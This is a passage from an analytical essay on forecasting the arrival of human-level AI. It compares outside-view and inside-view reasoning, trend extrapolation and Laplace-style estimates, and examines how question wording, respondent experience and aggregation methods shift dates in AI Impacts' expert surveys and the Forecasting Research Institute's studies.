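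For AI, Manheim guesses that Hanson would choose as the reference class supposedly revolutionary technologies that have not yet attracted much investment, and that Yudkowsky would choose the evolution of intelligence, sped up. He expects that a dozen AI researchers would supply at least another dozen classes. Yudkowsky has complained that this freedom lets people pick whichever class yields the answer they want, then claim they are only doing what superforecasters do. He holds that if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should call it that.

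By this standard human-level AI has no reference class at all, and Yudkowsky proposed another way to reason about such events. In the 2008 debate he divided forecasting problems by how well people understand the causes:

- If we can predict each part precisely, we can calculate an outcome that no one has ever seen, as engineers did for the first moon rocket. He called this the strong inside view.
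- If we have many past cases with similar causes, and human optimism is a danger, we should use the record and not adjust it for the reasons why this time will be different.
- If the causes themselves are changing, the record fails too. The best we can do is think through the causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions where the arguments are lopsided. He called this the weak inside view.

Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power. Human engineers produced that trend, so its pace presumably depends partly on how fast they think. In 2008, he wouldn't have bet against the trend continuing to 2015. But he thought that if minds a million times faster took over the engineering, progress should speed up, however long the old trend had lasted. Extending the curve past that point assumes that the trend will continue even though human engineers no longer produce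 it.

Yudkowsky distrusted the kind of long-run forecast that Hanson himself had made. Hanson listed perhaps four earlier transitions to faster growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and inferred from their timing that another was due within about a century, after which the economy would double every week to month. Yudkowsky asked why these transitions had resembled each other and whether the same causes were still operating. He argued that if nobody knows, we shouldn't be surprised when the pattern stops, as the rise in house prices had just done.

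Hanson replied that he wouldn't be very surprised either. He saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. He also objected that Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which few other analysts had adopted or tested on a variety of events, while Hanson's came from the study of economic growth. Yudkowsky was curious how past conflicts between trend-based and causal forecasts had turned out, but couldn't think of an example.

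The weak inside view is a poor argument for asking experts for a date directly, because it counts against their dates as well as extrapolated ones. Yudkowsky thought it could support "things should speed up here" but not a claim about how much the doubling time would shrink. He doubted that even a perfect reasoner could say in advance how long an AI would take to solve various problems. If he is right, nobody can supply a date for human-level AI, including the experts being asked.

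### Giving up the words

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, recommended that people stop using the term "outside view", though he had once urged them to use the outside view much more. He had heard someone say that any attempt to understand the takeoff of artificial general intelligence must rely on the outside view, since no one has seen it happen. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view works best when there are many past cases to learn from.

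He listed, from memory of hundreds of conversations, what people meant by "outside view." Besides reference-class forecasting, it could mean extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a large group, correcting for a bias, starting from an intuitive prior probability, or distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He had heard people call one well-known model of AI timelines both an outside view and an inside view. He estimated that only about 20 percent of uses of the term involved a reference class.

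Kokotajlo's main worry was that people transfer the reputation of reference-class forecasting, which good evidence supports in some settings, to methods that lack such evidence. For example, someone says that AI enthusiasts are biased toward early dates, and so moves their own estimate later "on the outside view". But they choose the size of the adjustment by intuition and ignore any biases in the other direction. They haven't looked at any records, which was how reference-class forecasting was originally meant to correct a bias. Kokotajlo suggested naming the method actually used, whether that is a reference class, an analogy, a trend, deference, or a wild guess.

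One reviewer of the essay agreed that people should be more specific but thought that banning the term "outside view" went too far. The reviewer had often made better predictions by remembering to take the outside view, and pointed out that "truth" and "entropy" are also misused but remain useful words. Another reviewer used "inside view" and "outside view" to distinguish looking at mechanisms from looking at patterns, without implying that science favors either. Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's milder version very sensible but stood by his own.

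Under Kokotajlo's proposal, Hanson's "outside view calculation" would be called a trend extrapolation, a method Kokotajlo says he loves. Direct answers are harder to relabel because a survey respondent who writes "2050" doesn't say whether the date comes from a trend, a model, colleagues' opinions or a guess.

Experts who name a date directly still have to choose what to compare AI to, though most never mention it. Alexander is unusually open about this choice. His *My AI Opinions* leaves some probability on dates after 2045 because he might be fundamentally wrong, because some smart people make the outside-view argument that AI will behave like a normal technology, and because he admits to naively overusing the rule that nothing ever happens. His direct forecast therefore includes an outside view, which he weighted by feel. Hanson also mixed the methods in 2008, when he accepted at face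 value both the progress of AI to date and the opinion of most older AI researchers that success was many decades away.

This makes direct answers hard to check before the date arrives. If Cardie says that language processing has come 20 percent of the way in twenty years, a colleague can list the tasks that programs still fail at and argue for 10 percent. If she says 2070 and gives no reasons, the colleague can only suggest a different year. Hanson similarly asked Yudkowsky to show how his concepts led to his conclusions. An interviewer can ask experts to explain their dates, but a reader then has to judge the explanation, and much of the appeal of asking an expert is not having to do that.

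### Averaging over several classes

Manheim proposes consulting several reference classes instead of choosing one. One commenter agreed that a collection of weak comparisons is probably much better than a single brittle one, but warned against weighting them all equally, because some are less relevant than others and some largely repeat each other. Occasionally the best mixture consists almost entirely of one model.

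In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson treated the inputs to AI research as trials, each of which might have produced artificial general intelligence but didn't. He used reference classes, such as other ambitious research goals, to estimate how likely success was at the start, then lowered that estimate to account for the failures so far.

A simple version shows how this works. Let p be the chance of success in the first year, and let n years have passed without success. A generalization of Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of success in the next m years as

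m / (m + n + 1/p − 1).

Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, to 2020 makes n 64, and the forecast covers the next 16 years, to 2036. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, the probability is 16/379, or about 4 percent. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives 9 percent, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5 percent. The choice of class therefore still matters, but a tenfold difference in the first-year chance makes only a sixfold difference in the result.

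Davidson's more elaborate calculation weights several such distributions and adjusts the weights to account for the failure to date. His central estimate was about 8 percent by 2036, and other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent. He called the judgments highly subjective and expected other people to get different results.

His method also weakens the claim that only direct answers can use knowledge about inputs. The trials can be years, researcher-years or amounts of computing. If computing grows quickly, each calendar year contains more trials than the last, and the forecast probability rises. Hanson's calculation ignores such growth because of how he set it up, but other calculations from the record can include it.

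Nobody in the discussion of Manheim's post knew how to weight the reference classes. One commenter noted that there are practically unlimited possible classes, and that the ones that come to mind reflect the forecaster's past experience. An average over them has the same bias, so the forecaster should widen the range of uncertainty by an amount that depends on how many classes they didn't consider. Another commenter, unsatisfied with Manheim's post, offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem of choosing between outside views by the end of the following year.

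Manheim doubted that weights were the answer. He replied that if you think of a stock price as a random walk, you can ask how much similar stocks fluctuate instead of looking for similar price levels, and the exact choice of stocks matters less. In forecasting tournaments, some superforecasters had built models from historical prices. Manheim says he easily beat them by reading the probabilities implied by stock option prices. In hard domains, he expects combining reference classes with an understanding of causes to work better than only searching for better classes.

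Manheim also described how a causal model can mislead. People forecasting COVID-19 deaths might begin with a rough trend and a wide margin of error. Later they would adopt an epidemic model, run it a hundred times with different infection rates, and get a narrow range that seemed to allow for everything. Then schools reopened, treatments improved or people changed their behavior, and the forecast failed because the model hadn't included these changes. Manheim thinks a little added complexity may improve the central estimate slightly while making the estimate of uncertainty far worse. Experts who use everything they know about AI to name a date run the same risk.

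## What the same survey found when it asked both ways

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked one pool of researchers both kinds of question, so it shows whether Grace's gap persists within a single pool. The organizers wanted to estimate the date of human-level AI in three ways "to reduce noise from unknown framing biases" (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). Two were direct questions, about HLMI and full automation of labor, and the third was Hanson's past-progress approach.

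### From a career to a date

For the past-progress question, respondents named the AI research area they had worked in longest and the number of years they had spent in it. They then estimated what percentage of the way the area had come from where it stood when they started to roughly human-level ability at its tasks. Finally, they said whether progress had been faster in the first half of those years, faster in the second half, or about the same in both.

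For example, if a researcher has worked in speech recognition for eight years and answers 20 percent, progress has averaged 2.5 percentage points a year. At that pace, the remaining 80 points would take another 32 years.

Hanson asked everyone about a twenty-year period. The ESPAI asked respondents about the time they had worked in their area, with distance measured from where the area stood when they started. Two people who agree completely about the history of speech recognition should therefore give different percentages if one started in 1996 and the other in 2011. The second person's forecast also depends only on the pace since 2011.

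These were quick judgments, since AI Impacts estimated that the whole 2016 questionnaire would take 12 minutes. In AI Impacts' printout, the past-progress questions are one of three sets labeled "4 of 7", so probably only about a third of the 352 respondents saw them, and 111 answered. The questions about HLMI and full automation came in part one, so people who answered the past-progress question had given their views on the timing of human-level AI a few minutes earlier.

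### The same median from both questions

In 2020, Asya Bergal, writing for AI Impacts, turned the past-progress answers into dates. She calculated each respondent's remaining time by simple extrapolation, subtracted the four years that had passed since the survey, and took the median. She did the same for Hanson's respondents.

| Respondents and question | Median years left, from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
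| Hanson's sample, past progress | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 ESPAI, past progress | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 ESPAI, direct question about HLMI | 36 | 2056 |

An answer of 5 percent in 2012 implies 380 years, and subtracting the eight years to 2020 gives the same 372. Two samples that answered much the same question about past progress gave dates more than three centuries apart, while two different questions in one sample gave the same date. This is strong evidence that asking about past progress is not enough by itself to push forecasts centuries into the future. Something about Hanson's respondents, or about how and when he asked them, must account for much of the gap.

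The exact match is partly luck. The direct figure comes from one version of the question, which asked for the number of years until HLMI had a 50 percent chance of existing. The median answer was 40 years, or 36 from 2020. Other respondents gave the probability of HLMI within 40 years, and their median was 30 percent, so they expected it later. When Grace and colleagues combined both versions, the 2016 survey's forecast was 2061. The question about full automation gave a median of 90 years, which doesn't match at all. Still, a five-year difference between the past-progress and HLMI dates would be tiny compared with the gap that puzzled Grace.

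Bergal used 107 of the 111 answers. She dropped the four that put progress at 100 percent or more because she was interested in subfields that had not yet reached human level. Counting them as "no years left" would have moved the median only two places down the ranking of answers, so dropping them probably matters little. But it is hard to justify under her rule that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, since finished subfields should count toward that median.

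Some of the counts on the page don't add up. Bergal divided the answers into those about machine learning as a whole, with a median of 32 years, and those about narrower subfields, with a median of 44. She counts 69 people in the first group and 70 in the second, a total of 139, which is more than the survey collected. She also gives 69 as the number of respondents with less than ten years in their area, so one of the figures may be a copying error. She reports 42 subfields, but her list, which she describes as complete, has 25 entries and includes image processing twice. These discrepancies don't affect the overall median of 36 years, but they make the comparison between broad and narrow areas less trustworthy.

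Equal medians also don't mean that each person gave consistent answers. Suppose three researchers name dates 20, 40 and 60 years away, and their past-progress answers imply 60, 40 and 20 years. Both medians are 40, but two of the three researchers gave answers 40 years apart. The ESPAI answers varied enough that this could have happened on a large scale. Four of the 107 extrapolations exceeded 1,000 years, and AI Impacts found that the direct predictions varied a lot too. Comparing the two answers from each person who gave both would show how consistent they were, but Bergal compared only the medians.

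The order of the questions could have made the answers agree more than they otherwise would. Someone who has just written "40 years" may choose a percentage that fits. Few people would calculate the exact percentage during a 12-minute survey, but a general feeling that AI is fairly close could easily influence both answers. About a quarter of the 2016 respondents had first answered the questions about jobs, which led to much later dates. If their past-progress answers also implied later dates than other people's, that would suggest the earlier question had influenced them.

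The two questions also concern different goals. Point C is rough parity with people at one subfield's tasks, while HLMI covers every task. If HLMI needs most subfields to reach point C, it should come some time after the median subfield does, so consistent respondents would have dated HLMI later. Grace and colleagues argue only that it would be surprising if most people expected their own area to reach point C far earlier or later than HLMI arrives.

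Point C is hard to define for some areas. The 2016 respondents worked on speech recognition and robotics, but also on learning theory, optimization and manifold learning (finding simple structure in data with many variables). People don't do manifold learning in any ordinary sense, so a researcher who answers "30 percent of the way to human level" must have made up a standard.

### Newcomers and veterans

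Hanson suggested a reason for the difference between his results and the ESPAI's. In an email to AI Impacts in February 2020, he pointed out that he had limited his sample to people with at least twenty years in a field, and asked whether AI Impacts could do the same. Bergal divided the 2016 answers by experience:

| Years in the area | People | Median years left, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 69 | 24 |
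| 10 or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 or more (also counted in the row above) | 8 | 142 |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |

Limiting the sample to veterans makes the forecast about four times as long, at 142 years. The 372 years from Hanson's sample is still 2.6 times that. The remaining difference could have several causes: the ESPAI covered only machine learning researchers, Hanson had collected some of his answers as early as 2012, and eight people are too few for a reliable median. The 142 years is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, and one of the eight answers implied more than 1,000 years.

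The medians look strange when converted back into percentages. Counted from 2016, people with under ten years in their area had a median of 28 years to go, and those with at least twenty years had 146. For someone five years into an area, 28 years left means that the area has covered 15 percent of the distance in that time. For someone twenty years in, 146 years left means 12 percent. But the second person has seen the same five years plus the fifteen before them, and should normally report more progress. If the two worked in the same area, both could be right only if it had slipped slightly backward for fifteen years and then made all its progress in the last five.

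Bergal suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, or that less experienced researchers may overestimate how significant the progress is. The first explanation is partly plausible, because the years from 2011 to 2016 included the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The more experienced researchers may also have worked in areas that progressed more slowly.

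Alternatively, people may choose a percentage to express "some progress, but a long way to go" and hardly consider how many years it covers. Simple extrapolation then makes the forecast proportional to the number of years the person has worked in the area. An answer of 15 percent gives 28 years to go for someone with five years in the area, 57 for someone with ten, and 113 for someone with twenty. Much of the increase in the table could come from this arithmetic rather than from anything the veterans know.

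Which forecast is better depends on which explanation is right. If progress has sped up and will continue at its new pace, the newcomers' 24 years is the better forecast, because their answers cover only the recent period. If the recent burst is temporary, or newcomers are too impressed by it, the veterans' forecast is better. If people largely ignore the length of the period, neither forecast is very informative, and Hanson's results are also in doubt, since all his respondents had long careers.

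In the 2023 round, by contrast, Grace and colleagues divided respondents into four groups by time in the field and found no significant difference in their direct answers about when they expected HLMI. The groups had only 36 to 65 people each, so the survey could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected a difference as large as the one between 24 and 86 years.

Together, the two rounds suggest that Grace's gap does exist among veterans. They seem to name about the same dates as everyone else, but their past-progress answers imply dates perhaps a century later. The gap disappears in the survey as a whole because most respondents are relatively new to their area. Nearly two-thirds of those in Bergal's calculation had been in their area for less than ten years, and the median in 2023 was five years. Because this inference combines two different rounds, the direct answers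 of the eight veterans from 2016 would be a better test.

### Faster in the second half

The respondents' views about acceleration bear on Bergal's first explanation. In every round that Grace and colleagues report, most people said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there:

| Round | Second half faster | First half faster | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
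| 2016 | 67% | 10% | 23% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% | 23% |

Grace and colleagues take the answers as a sign that AI progress has accelerated over respondents' careers. The majority is large enough to make this likely, but people may remember recent advances better. The periods they compared are also short. Someone with the median five years of experience is comparing the last two and a half years with the two and a half before, so a single breakthrough could decide the answer.

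The 2022 round ended in August, before ChatGPT was released, and the 2023 round took place afterward. Between the two rounds, the share of people who reported acceleration rose by only four percentage points, while the direct forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Researchers therefore seem to have changed their dates for reasons other than a new view of how fast their own areas were progressing. They may have been impressed by progress in other areas, which the past-progress question doesn't cover.

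If the acceleration continues, correcting for it would move the past-progress date in the 2016 survey to before 2056, the date from the direct question. That would reverse the usual gap between the two dates for these respondents.

Whether the past pace continues also depends on what caused it. In 2016 AI Impacts asked another group how much less progress there would have been over ten years if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20. The median answer was 50 percent less, and 30 percent less if researcher effort had been halved instead. If these answers are about right, progress can keep its past pace only if computing keeps getting cheaper or something else makes up the difference. But researchers may not be good at such estimates. When AI Impacts repeated these questions in 2023, Grace and colleagues found so many answers of 0 and 100 percent that they suspected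 people had misunderstood the questions.

### The 2023 round

In the 2023 results, which Grace and colleagues published in October 2025, the past-progress forecast was again close to the direct one for HLMI. The median extrapolation reached human-level performance in 19 years, while the direct questions gave 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. Different people answered the two direct questions, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for full automation, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The direct forecast was later than the extrapolation by 5 years for HLMI and by 74 years for full automation, the opposite of the pattern Grace had seen in 2015.

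The 19 years is a plain median, but the 24 years comes from a more complicated calculation. Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls. For example, when a sizable minority expect HLMI very late or never, they delay the year in which the average curve reaches 50 percent more than they would delay a median of individual dates. Because the two figures were calculated so differently, the five-year difference between them means little.

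The extrapolation may overstate the time left. The formula printed in the paper's appendix divides the years a person has worked in the area by the fraction of progress, which gives the total time from when that person started, but it doesn't subtract the years already worked. If the researchers calculated the 19 years this way, the time left is closer to 14 years for someone with the median five years of experience. The past-progress date would then be about 2037, ten years before the direct one.

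The researchers also kept answers of exactly 100 percent, which Bergal had dropped. This makes the 2023 median somewhat earlier than her method would. They excluded three answers that were below 0 or above 100 percent. Three other people had answered 0 percent, which implies an infinite wait, and the researchers replaced those zeros with a tiny fraction so that the division would work. The replacement hardly affects the median, because these answers are at the far end of the ranking either way. Grace and colleagues describe the goal of these questions as "a very rough estimate".

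Even so, the two rounds provide a check on simple extrapolation. In 2016 the median past-progress answer implied another 40 years. At the same pace, about 33 years should have remained in 2023, but the new answers implied 19 at most. Either progress sped up, or the 2023 respondents judged it more generously. They came from more conferences, and if they were also newer to their areas than the 2016 respondents, that alone could have shortened the forecast.

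The direct answers changed by a similar amount. The combined date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, a shift of 14 years. The past-progress date also moved 14 years, from 2056 to 2042, or more if the 19 years include time already worked. The past-progress answers were therefore no steadier than the direct ones in these surveys, although Hanson's argument suggests they should be, because they depend on what people have seen rather than on how they imagine the future.

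The agreement between the two methods in 2016 therefore did not make either forecast dependable. Both gave dates in the late 2050s or soon after, but seven years later similar researchers answering the same questions gave dates in the 2040s. If the later answers are closer to the truth, both of the earlier forecasts were too late. AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 results, headlined "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", includes no forecast from past progress.

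## How wording moves the answers

The arguments for both kinds of question assume that experts already hold an opinion, and differ over which question brings it out. A third position is that experts may have no settled opinion. If a change of wording that shouldn't matter moves researchers' dates by decades, part of the answer comes from the wording. Adamczewski mentions this view in a footnote to his analysis of the ESPAI, where he writes that purists might call expert opinion on AI dates "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree. Grace and colleagues conclude, less drastically, that large framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of even the combined answers.

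### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

Half of the ESPAI's respondents get the fixed-probabilities wording, which asks how many years it will take for an event to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having happened. The other half get the fixed-years wording, which usually asks for the chance that the event will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a definite view has in mind a curve of the event's probability rising over time, and gives three points on it under either wording.

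If the wording made no difference, the medians of the two groups would match. Suppose half the respondents think that HLMI reaches even odds within 40 years. Then half of them give it at least a 50 percent chance at 40 years, so the median probability at 40 years is 50 percent, however much individuals disagree. In 2016 it was 30 percent. The medians that AI Impacts published for that round allow the same comparison for other milestones:

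| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Years ahead | Chance implied by the years people named | Chance people gave for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver's job | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson's job | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon's job | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 10% | 3% |

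The fixed-years wording always gives the lower chance, and so a later forecast, except for one tie. The surgeon's row is perhaps the most troubling, because a medical student would make different decisions if told "90 percent by then" rather than "even odds by then."

The effect persisted in 2023, when researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put HLMI 34 years away if asked about fixed years and 17 years away if asked about fixed probabilities. Adamczewski's table of raw medians also shows a factor of two. The fixed-probabilities group put even odds at 20 years, while the fixed-years group put them at 40 and gave only a 30 percent chance at 20. Wording had mattered about as much in 2016, when researchers expected HLMI much later and the same mismatch, 50 percent against 30, appeared at 40 years.

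Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports it in both AI experts and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and says that nobody knows which wording gives the more reliable answers. We can't find out by scoring past forecasts because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes, experts have no track record on this particular event. Grace mentions a related effect in *Things I believe about making surveys, after making some surveys*. People asked only for the 10 percent date give a consistently different answer from people also asked for the 50 and 90 percent dates.

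One reader of Grace's list suggested that people have in mind a set of probability curves that all seem reasonable, rather than a single curve. For example, someone might accept any date from 20 to 60 years away as the point of even odds. If they name the earliest year that any of their curves allows when asked for a year, but the lowest probability that any curve allows when asked for the chance within 40 years, their answers would differ in the observed direction. Another reader doubted that anything so orderly happens, and expected their own answer to be an arbitrary point within the range, which would shift with the wording and perhaps with irrelevant circumstances. On either account, people's beliefs limit their answers to a range, since they would reject 2 years or 2,000, but where they answer within that range depends on the question.

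The effect looks weaker outside the ESPAI. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues used both wordings to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system will be able to perceive and feel from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Researchers given dates put the median chance at 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100. Those given probabilities named 2030 for a 10 percent chance, 2050 for 50 percent and 2100 for 90 percent. Fixed dates again gave the later forecast for 2100, with 70 percent instead of 90, but 25 percent by 2034 fits well between the other group's answers for 2030 and 2050. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the middle dates, they found no significant difference between the wordings (p = .882).

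The difference at the far end may also arise because people who were given probabilities and asked for years couldn't answer "never". Among the researchers, the median chance that AI will never have such experience was 10 percent and the average was 29 percent. Anyone who puts that chance above 10 percent can't accurately name a year when the chance of AI having such experience will reach 90 percent, and may just write down a distant one.

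### Every task, or every job

The gap between the dates for HLMI and FAOL is several times larger than the effect of the time wording. The dates that Grace and colleagues report show how it changed from round to round:

| Round | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

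The difference is even larger at short range. In 2016 the median chance within 20 years was 10 percent for HLMI and 0.01 percent for FAOL, a thousandfold difference. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but they list differences between the two sets of questions that could matter.

The FAOL respondents had just estimated when machines could do four jobs, plus a fifth that they expected to be among the last automated. In 2016, their median answers for the fifth job were 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. For FAOL they were 50, 90 and 200. It looks as though many people more or less repeated the number they had just written. This is sensible, since machines can't do every job until they can do the last one. People who get the HLMI question must also allow for the hardest task, but nothing prompts them to think of one. In 2016 they put HLMI at 40 years, while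 the FAOL group put the job of AI researcher at 50, although a machine that does every task better than people would presumably do AI research too.

On this explanation, the job questions improve the answer by making people think about the hard cases. Grace defends such sequences in her list of advice, provided they help people think in a way they would endorse. But a sequence can also mislead people by leaving them with an extreme example in mind. Someone who has just searched for the job that is hardest to imagine a machine doing may answer "100 years" mainly because they can't picture it.

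Another difference is that only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Those who answered about FAOL could allow for wars and collapses. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not much. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the 2023 results, HLMI has a 50 percent chance by 2047, while FAOL has only a 20 percent chance by 2051. If the two events are otherwise the same and a disruption would stop both, respondents would have to see at least a 60 percent chance of such a disruption within three decades to produce this gap.

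People may also read "task" and "occupation" differently. A surgeon performs tasks, but the word "surgeon" also suggests being responsible for a patient and dealing with whatever goes wrong. A researcher used to benchmarks might take "task" to mean something short and well defined. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey team has called the view that the two questions are equivalent "reasonably disputed". If respondents had different events in mind, the gap would reflect misunderstanding more than unstable beliefs, but knowing this would not help a reader who wants a date.

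An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some respondents the FAOL question without the jobs and others the FAOL question with the assumption about disruption. If the jobs are responsible, the first group's dates should move most of the way toward those for HLMI.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a 2023 study of extinction risk. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. When the institute instead asked for a chance of "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. That is 750,000 times lower, as Yarrow Bouchard points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025).

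The second version changed both the format and the examples. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some readers thought the examples had lowered the answers. Another thought the format alone was enough to do so, because "0.1 percent" sounds like a low estimate and "1 in a thousand" like a high one, though they are equal. One reader proposed a test that would swap the examples. Some people would answer in percentages after seeing examples with tiny probabilities, such as a newborn's chance of becoming US president, while others would answer in odds after seeing more ordinary probabilities, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die.

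An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected the effect to be smaller for experts, because most already had views on the subject, and for superforecasters, because they are more fluent with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since one a thousand times smaller would change the estimate 750-fold. Grace and colleagues say a similar effect might apply to their own respondents, though technical training may protect them.

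The factor of 750,000 does not carry over to AI dates. It concerns tiny probabilities, which people rarely handle and which are awkward to express as percentages, since 1 percent already feels like nearly nothing. A question about the year of even odds involves no tiny probabilities, but the fixed-years wording does when the event seems remote, as with the 0.01 percent for FAOL within 20 years. Whether respondents meant 0.01 percent or 1 percent matters little unless someone later fits a curve through that answer.

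### A question about a future vote

Bouchard mainly criticized a question in the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey about the future of AI. Its only options were slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard argued that calling this "slow" could lead people to expect more progress, and that the lowest option should have described little or no progress.

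One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some people had told the team that AI had already reached the slow scenario, while Bouchard put the chance of reaching it by 2030 well below 1 in 1,000. People disagreed so widely about existing systems that no set of three scenarios would have looked neutral to everyone. But Bouchard was right that asking only one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. The institute said it was including framing tests in LEAP.

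The second dispute was about what respondents had been asked. The report originally gave the average expert's probability of rapid progress as 23 percent. The question, however, was what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. titotal, a writer on the EA Forum, took up the point and showed how far apart the two can be. Suppose you think that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. You also expect 90 percent of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens, and 20 percent to say so if it doesn't. The average share you expect is

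0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36 percent.

Your best answer is 36 percent if the organizers score forecasts by squared error, as LEAP did. If they score by absolute error, it is 20 percent, the share in the more likely case. So a person whose own estimate is 23 percent should write 36 or 20, depending on a scoring rule that few people would think about after reading three and a half pages of scenarios. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had instead answered the plain question about the chance of rapid progress.

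The institute corrected its report in December 2025, and the report now gives 23 percent as the predicted share of panelists. Its researchers defended asking about the panel because the answer can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They also said each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted both points and suggested asking for the plain probability as well as a prediction that can be scored.

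In this case the belief may have been stable. The analysts treated a number as the answer to a question they hadn't asked, and the same mistake can happen with past-progress questions.

### When the right answer is known

Nobody can say which wording about AI is closer to the truth, but researchers have run similar comparisons on everyday tasks. People tend to underestimate how long a large task will take and overestimate how long a small one will take, so their answers imply that they work faster on large tasks. In *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes*, Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen (2011) instead asked people how much work they could do in a given time. The pattern reversed, and people seemed to expect to work faster in short periods than in long ones. Students estimated reading tasks in two of the four studies, IT professionals estimated software projects in another, and people imagined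 a familiar walk in the last.

In the full title's example, someone who says they need five minutes to read two pages may also say they can read four pages in five minutes. A person's reading speed doesn't depend on whether an interviewer mentions pages or minutes first. Halkjelsvik and colleagues suggest that people underestimate large amounts relative to small ones, whatever the amount measures. So when the answer is a long time, people give too short a time and the work seems fast, but when the answer is a large amount of work, they give too little and the work seems slow.

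This tendency could partly explain the discrepancy that Grace noticed in 2015. People answering a direct question estimate how long a huge amount of work will take, so their dates should be too early. People answering the past-progress question estimate how much of the work was done in twenty years, so their fractions should be too small and the extrapolated dates too late. The same tendency could also explain why people in the ESPAI give low probabilities when asked about distant years, but early years when asked about high probabilities. This is an analogy, since Halkjelsvik and colleagues studied short tasks and ordinary projects, which can be measured in familiar units such as pages or kilometers. If the analogy holds, the two kinds of question bias answers in opposite directions, and the true date lies somewhere in between.

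Another experiment gives more encouraging evidence about what people know. A computer showed 619 adults a hundred numbers between 1 and 10, each for 0.6 seconds, and asked them to predict another hundred drawn from the same source. Some gave direct answers, such as the value of the 11th or 90th number if the new hundred were lined up from lowest to highest. Others built a bar chart by placing a hundred virtual balls in ten columns, and the researchers read the same values off the chart.

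The charts were much more accurate than the direct answers. Their average error was 0.94 units, compared with 2.09 for the direct answers, and 49 percent of their values were exactly right, compared with 26 percent. Ranges meant to cover 80 percent of the balls covered about 82 percent when people drew the chart and 48 percent when they stated the ends of the range. Showing the same numbers in a different order, which should make no difference, moved the direct answers by 1.2 units and the charts by 0.4.

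So people can know something about a subject even when their answers shift for irrelevant reasons. The people in this experiment had a good picture of the numbers, but their answers to the direct questions distorted it. They had also just seen all the relevant data, which no one has for the arrival of human-level AI, so the experiment is a better model for a question like the one Kahneman put to Seymour Fox. An expert who remembers how long twenty similar projects took could place twenty markers on a chart of years, which would show the spread and the failures as well as the average.

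### From the answers to a headline date

Analysts' choices can change the published date even when the wording stays the same. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve to each respondent's three points, but the curve has only two parameters, so it generally can't pass through all three. One respondent thought an event 90 percent likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every point. The combined result hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable, though Adamczewski had expected the change to matter.

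The method of averaging matters more. Averaging the years people name doesn't work, because a few enormous answers dominate the mean. In 2023, the mean number of years until an even chance of FAOL was 784,000, while the median was 70. Grace and colleagues instead average everyone's probability for each year. Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year, and also pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight.

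| 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
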